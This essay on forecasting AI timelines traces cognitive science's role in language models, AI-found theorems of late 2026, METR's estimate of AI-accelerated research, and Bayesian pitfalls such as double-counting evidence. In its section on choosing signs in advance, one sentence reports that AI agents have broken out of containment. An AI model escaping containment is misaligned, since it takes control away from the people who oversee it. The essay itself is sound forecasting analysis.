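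These lags are too long and varied to be much use for predicting timing. If someone in 1990 had correctly identified Elman's network as a precursor, adding the shortest of the five lags would have given a date of 2018 for conversing machines, and adding the longest would have given 2057. Nobody in 1990 could have known any of the five lags.

An observer at the time would also have had trouble singling out Elman's work. In 1977 Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had proposed that people understand stories by using scripts, such as the usual order of events in a restaurant. Other cognitive scientists were building general theories of problem-solving from explicit rules. Both programmes looked at least as relevant to conversation as Elman's network, which had a vocabulary of 29 words, but neither became part of today's language models. Many cognitive scientists also thought connectionism, the approach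 Elman used, was a mistake. In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a critique of a network that Rumelhart and McClelland had trained to form English past tenses, arguing that it could not replace grammatical rules. The field still had not agreed on what counted as progress by 2025.

Engineers also may not have needed the psychologists. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics of backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it to train networks in 1974. Somebody would probably have applied backpropagation to language eventually. But the people who kept working on neural networks when they were unfashionable were often interested in the mind. Hinton, whose first degree was in experimental psychology, taught Ilya Sutskever, who later helped develop the GPT models at OpenAI. Without those researchers, the same ideas might have arrived much later.

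### What AI researchers cited

The share of AI papers in *Cognitive Science* fell, but citations are more direct evidence of whether AI researchers still needed the sciences of the mind. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle and colleagues (2023) examined about 77,000 papers on language processing and 3.1 million of the citations in them. Less than 8 per cent went to linguistics and less than 3 per cent to psychology.

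They also calculated a diversity index, which is the probability that two citations chosen at random go to different fields:

**diversity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)**

Each p is one field's share of the citations. If 80 per cent go to computer science and the rest are spread thinly across many fields, the index is about 0.36. Language researchers were citing other sciences least when language models were learning to converse. Wahle and colleagues found that the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest value on record.

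*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank et al., 2019) found a similar change in AI as a whole. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art unusually often, while recent ones drew most on mathematics and computer science. Social scientists had not increased their citations of AI in proportion to its growth.

These counts miss the influence of older work, because researchers stop citing what everyone knows. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, cites no psychology, but it also doesn't cite the 1986 work on backpropagation, the method needed to train its network. Citations are better evidence about recent work. If language researchers in the 2010s had depended on new findings from psychology, they would have had to cite them, because the findings would not yet have been in textbooks. The low share is therefore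 good evidence that new psychology contributed little, but weak evidence about how much older psychology contributed.

AI researchers have since found other uses for psychology. *The Incomplete Bridge* (2025) analysed 1,006 papers on large language models from leading AI conferences and the 2,544 psychology publications they cited. The AI papers date from 2023 to 2025, when chatbots were already in wide use, so they provide little evidence about what it took to build one.

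### Three dates

A forecaster in 2010, 2015 or 2019 did not know which advances would matter. The table shows roughly what she could have seen, and whether she would have been right to predict that a program would soon pass five-minute tests with lay judges.

| Year | Psychology and cognitive science | Computer science | Passed within ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Rival theories of the mind, with neural networks as one of several | Models based on word counts, with the first clear gains from neural networks | No |
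| 2015 | Failed replications, and impressive learning without neural networks | Networks that translate and hold short, erratic conversations | Yes, in the tenth year |
| 2019 | No common theory, but evidence that networks learn grammar | GPT-2, and signs that larger models improve predictably | Yes, in the sixth year |

In 2010 *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published opposing articles by psychologists who explained thought through structured probabilities and others who explained it through neural networks. A forecaster who thought that conversation required a settled theory of the mind would have taken this disagreement as a reason to lower her estimate of the chance that machines would converse by 2020. In computer science, Mikolov and colleagues had just used a neural language model to reduce a speech recogniser's errors by about 18 per cent. This improvement was about as likely whether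 conversing machines were ten years away or forty, so it justified little change in the estimate. Forecasters following either field would have been right to doubt that machines would converse by 2020, but the lack of a settled theory of the mind was a poor reason for that doubt.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported that most of the psychology findings it retested had failed to replicate, which added to existing doubts about the field. That year Brenden Lake and colleagues published a program that learned a new handwritten character from a single example, and judges could barely distinguish its drawings from people's. The program used a structured probabilistic model rather than a neural network. Someone impressed by this work could reasonably have forecast faster progress in AI, but a different approach later succeeded.

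The computer scientists had more direct evidence. Networks could now translate whole sentences, and Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le had trained one on film subtitles to hold a conversation. Its replies were often sensible, but when they asked about its job it said it was a lawyer, and when they rephrased the question it said it was a doctor. That year Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun wrote in *Nature* that they expected neural networks to have a large effect on language understanding within a few years. This evidence justified a moderate increase in the forecast but not a large one, since nobody had shown that more training would fix the inconsistency.

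In 2019 cognitive science and computer science gave conflicting evidence. Cognitive scientists were debating whether their discipline had failed, and critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks could not reach real understanding without built-in knowledge and reasoning. Meanwhile OpenAI's GPT-2 was writing several coherent paragraphs at a time, and researchers at Baidu had reported in 2017 that the errors of language models fell predictably as the training data grew. Suppose a forecaster gave machines a 20 per cent chance of passing within ten years. Suppose she also thought such results had a 60 per cent chance of appearing by 2019 if machines would pass in that time, and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises her forecast to 43 per cent. The 60 and 20 per cent chances of seeing these results are guesses, and someone who regarded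 GPT-2 as another pair of Shieber's springs would have put them closer together.

Some of the most useful evidence against that view came from researchers who tested the networks with methods from psycholinguistics, the psychology of language. In 2018 Kristina Gulordava and colleagues tested whether networks trained only to predict words could make a verb agree with a distant subject. Some of the test sentences were grammatical but meaningless, so the networks could not rely on meaning or familiar phrases. In Italian, the networks did nearly as well as people. Networks that had only memorised phrases would have failed, so the result was better evidence of progress than a fluent paragraph.

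Cognitive science supplied several foundations of language models decades before anyone could use them, and later some good ways of measuring the models. By 1990 psychologists and cognitive scientists had already published the idea of training a layered network to predict the next word. Language models still needed an architecture that could learn from far more text, and the text and computing power to train it. None of these depended on a new discovery about the mind, and engineers supplied them with little recent help from cognitive science. A forecaster who looked only at how fast psychology was advancing in the 2010s would have missed this, because slow progress in a science is evidence of delay only if AI still needs something from it.

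## Scientific progress that AI itself now produces

In the earlier cases, people did the science, and forecasters asked whether AI would need it. By late 2026, AI was doing a good deal of the science. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that its models had found, including answers to questions that theoretical computer scientists had worked on for decades. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called that day one of the biggest in mathematical history. AI itself therefore produced a burst of the kind of progress that some people watch for as a sign of coming AI.

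### Three explanations for a burst of progress

When a neighbouring science suddenly speeds up, developers may later use the new findings to build better AI. The science and AI may instead share a common cause, such as cheaper computing or more funding. Or existing AI may have caused the speed-up.

| Evidence | Precursor | Common cause | Result of existing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The science speeds up before AI does | Both speed up together | The science speeds up soon after more capable models appear |
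| Mechanism | Developers use the findings | Both fields use the same computers, money or people | Models find the results |
| Who did the work | Mostly people | People in both fields | Mostly AI |

The traditional argument, in which a forecaster sees scientific progress and expects AI to follow after a lag, works only if the science is a precursor to the AI. If the two have a common cause, she can usually measure that cause directly. For example, once she knows how fast computing is getting cheaper, a burst of theorems that merely reflects cheaper computing has a likelihood ratio of 1. If existing AI produced the burst, it is evidence of what that AI can do. This may change her forecast a great deal if she had underestimated the models, but not if she already knew how good they were.

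The explanations can overlap. If a model discovered a better way of training models, the discovery would be both a result of AI progress and a precursor to more of it. This possibility underlies the shortest forecasts of late 2026.

Timing is the least reliable of the three kinds of evidence, because companies choose when to publish. OpenAI's preprints of 6 October carried dates as early as 23 September, so the release made the progress look more sudden than it was. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, and that OpenAI released its own later that day. The conjecture dates from the late 1970s and concerns which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. Rivalry may explain why both proofs appeared on one day, but they established bounds of different strength, and two companies are unlikely to have solved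 such an old problem at once unless both had models capable of it.

### Three theorems and their uses

OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which a player colours the points of a network, and each link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which a player can satisfy nearly all the rules from those in which she can satisfy hardly any. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard.

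The proof doesn't look like human work. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, told Aaronson that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" instead of using the codes specialists had relied on. People were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

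The theorem is of very little use to developers because it limits what a fast algorithm can guarantee for every possible input, and they have always trained neural networks without such guarantees.

OpenAI's AI also proved that L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, enough to keep track of a few positions in its input but not to copy the input. BPL is the class it can solve with the same amount of memory if it can also flip coins and occasionally be wrong. The theorem means that coin flips don't let such a computer solve any more problems. Aaronson writes that nobody seriously doubted this, so the news was that an AI could prove it. The computers that train AI have plenty of memory and can easily generate random numbers, so this theorem doesn't help developers either.

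The result on matrix multiplication looks much more like a precursor, because neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) traces the history of the search for it. Volker Strassen lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.81 in 1969, others had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI found a method that reaches 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can do better.

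For grids with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^(9/4) is only a billion. But the exponent leaves out a constant factor. If the new method takes C × n^(9/4) steps, it is faster than the obvious one only when:

**n > C^(4/3)**

If C were a trillion, the grids would need more than 10¹⁶ rows, far too many for any computer to store. Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing. The November proof also rules out the even faster methods people had hoped for, and with them one imaginable way to make AI cheaper.

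The matrix result is good evidence that AI caused the burst. Between 1990 and 2024 people lowered the exponent from about 2.376 to 2.371. OpenAI's AI then lowered it by 0.12 in a few weeks. Cheaper computers or better-funded mathematicians are unlikely to have produced such a jump on their own, though cheaper computing contributed by making the AI possible. Three groups of researchers then re-proved or extended the AI's October method, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained it to other specialists before the end of the month.

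The theorems are weak evidence as precursors but strong evidence of ability. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson says he never expected a proof of any exponent above 2 to be much easier than a proof that P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) reports a result that is evidence of the same kind. AI settled a question about quantum computing that Aaronson helped to pose in 2009, but the proof doesn't change how anyone builds a quantum computer.

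In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, and they were right about the timing. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls being asked on the evening of 19 November 2026 whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. He woke to the news that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

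The proof weakens the distinction Armstrong and colleagues drew between insight and "grind", since money and computing power can now produce some insights. If that is also true of insights about AI, the Median Group's straight line through past discoveries is a poor guide to future ones.

### From mathematics to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took that step on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

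Patel argued that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models do best, in which a researcher tries an enormous number of ideas, borrows from neighbouring subjects and keeps whatever works. He was not arguing that the theorems would help anyone build AI, and he pointed out that progress in deep learning had needed little new theory. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems in a school mathematics contest, but in 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward.

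The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answered that this matters less in AI research, where laboratories want models that perform better and don't care about theory for its own sake.

That is a fair reply to Ord, but the analogy has another weakness. A computer can check a proof with certainty and little computation. A laboratory may have to run thousands of chips for weeks to test whether a training method works at full scale, and the result can still be ambiguous. An AI that is excellent at proposing ideas would then spend much of its time waiting for experiments.

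Measurements from inside the laboratories are more direct evidence. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also gives success rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI announced a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that October, and someone who had extrapolated from the theorems would have expected its agents to do better at ordinary engineering.

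Success at tasks is also not the same as faster progress. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its measures of activity, because research has many bottlenecks. People at the company still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results were worth pursuing.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

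The estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check most of it, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

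### How one report moved a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, named METR's report as the biggest single reason it brought its forecasts forward. The group forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it an even chance of happening before 2029. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the group's forecasters now thought it likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

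From METR's figures they derived a speed-up due to AI of 1.7 times. One can get this by taking 80 per cent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale:

**2^0.8 ≈ 1.7**

The same calculation gives 1.3 if the overall speed-up was 1.4, and less than 1.1 if the speed-up was 1.1. The group's forecast therefore depends heavily on which value in METR's range is correct.

Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Such an unlikely result is evidence against the model, the measurement or both. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed the model, though they were not sure where it had gone wrong. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. The date was later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

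The group had already changed its forecast several times. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous forecast, mainly because the group had improved its model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date earlier again after agents improved faster than the group had expected. Forecasters who respond to evidence should be expected to move their dates in both directions, but these revisions also show how uncertain each date is.

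Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, inferred a longer timeline from the same events. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mainly about whether AI can keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to make that likely.

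The theorems are barely relevant to that disagreement. They show that AI can reason well enough to make important discoveries, which both men could accept, but they don't show how many discoveries about AI could still be made without additional chips to test them on.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Now that AI itself produces scientific progress, a forecaster can easily count one development as two. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers by the end of 2028. She then learns that models can find long, original proofs. She thinks the probability that models could do this by now is 0.6 if AI will be able to replace those researchers by the end of 2028, and 0.2 if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises her forecast to 43 per cent.

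Next she reads that theoretical computer science has had a burst of progress. She thinks such a burst has a probability of 0.9 if models can find such proofs, and 0.1 if people have to manage without them. Before she knew anything about the models, the probability of a burst would have been:

- 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 if the outcome is near
- 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if it is not

That is a ratio of 2.2. If she multiplies her odds by 3 and then by 2.2, her forecast rises to 63 per cent.

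The 2.2 would be right for someone who had heard about the theorems but not about the models. She already knows that models can find proofs, so for her the burst has a probability of 0.9 whether the outcome is near or not. The second ratio is 1, and she should stay at 43 per cent. In general, when A is the evidence she already has and B is the new evidence:

**second likelihood ratio = P(B | near, A) / P(B | not near, A)**

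This would be above 1 if the burst included something developers could use, such as a better training method. The burst would then be a precursor as well as a result.

Other people's forecasts can also be mistaken for independent evidence. Patel and the AI Futures Project announced much shorter timelines within three days of each other, and both cited METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues compared half a dozen methods, most of which pointed to 2027 and none to later than mid-2028. But several of the methods used METR's estimate or other figures from Anthropic. If those figures are wrong, every method that used them will be off, so the agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

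### What paper counts now measure

The number of mathematics papers has begun to grow explosively, according to the mathematician Daniel Litt (*The End of Mathematics*, 2026). Someone who measured progress by the number of papers would conclude that mathematicians were suddenly discovering far more.

AI makes papers easier to write, so the number of papers would have soared even without more discoveries. The increase is therefore little evidence of scientific progress, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

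The count of journal papers can also miss real progress, because OpenAI and Anthropic put many of their most important proofs in their own online repositories. Counting the files there would not help much, because the Unique Games proof would count the same as a minor lemma. OpenAI describes its collection as raw research data, and in October, after someone found a sign error, it withdrew three manuscripts that no computer had checked.

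More theorems do not necessarily mean better explanations. When OpenAI released its 372 results, Aaronson thought that almost none of the proofs were yet understood by any human. Litt imagines, as a scenario to avoid rather than a prediction, a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics yet mathematical progress stalls. This problem matters for judging whether people's knowledge is advancing, but not for forecasting AI's abilities, since a proof that nobody understands still shows that AI could find it.

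### Choosing signs in advance

Aaronson writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists would readily have named the signs that should make them worry about AI, including AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving Millennium Prize problems. He complains that now that both have happened, people say nobody ever doubted AI could do such things, and name a new sign. Few of the sceptics had written down a probability, so they could reinterpret the evidence afterwards.

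Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote down their predictions in a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measures named in the scenario were advancing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75. By November, METR's estimate of the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, so both can be correct. Forecasters who had not committed to particular measures could have quoted whichever comparison they preferred.

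In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way of finding better signs. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). They asked each person which events in the coming years would substantially change their view of the risk from AI, and then which further events would matter if those happened. The interviews produced 75 questions. The resulting tree has a probability at each branch.

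Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and how the answer to each question would change that estimate. The study rated each question by its value of information, which depends on how likely each answer is and how much it would change the forecast. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

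The panel had only eight people, and they were predicting how their own views would change. The study therefore shows that interviews can find questions forecasters consider important, but not that the answers will make their forecasts more accurate.

A forecaster can make a rough version of the calculation herself. Let p be her current forecast, a the probability of seeing the sign if the outcome is near, and b the probability of seeing it otherwise. The average size of the change in her forecast, whichever way it goes, is:

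**average change = 2 × p × (1 − p) × |a − b|**

The table uses the same 20 per cent forecast as before, with invented probabilities for three signs that might appear by the end of 2027.

| Sign | Chance if near | Chance if not | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves that P ≠ NP | 60% | 50% | 3 points |
| A leading laboratory dismisses all its human AI researchers | 5% | 0.25% | 1.5 points |
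| Outside evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace of progress at three laboratories | 70% | 20% | 16 points |

The dismissals have by far the highest likelihood ratio, 20, and would raise her forecast to 83 per cent, but they are so unlikely by then, even if the outcome is near, that waiting for them will probably teach her very little. A proof that P ≠ NP would be a historic achievement, but after November 2026 she might expect one on either timeline. The evaluators' finding is the least dramatic of the three but by far the most useful, provided that she decides beforehand how they should measure the pace. That may be difficult, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's own tests that the abilities AI needs for such research are also becoming harder to measure.
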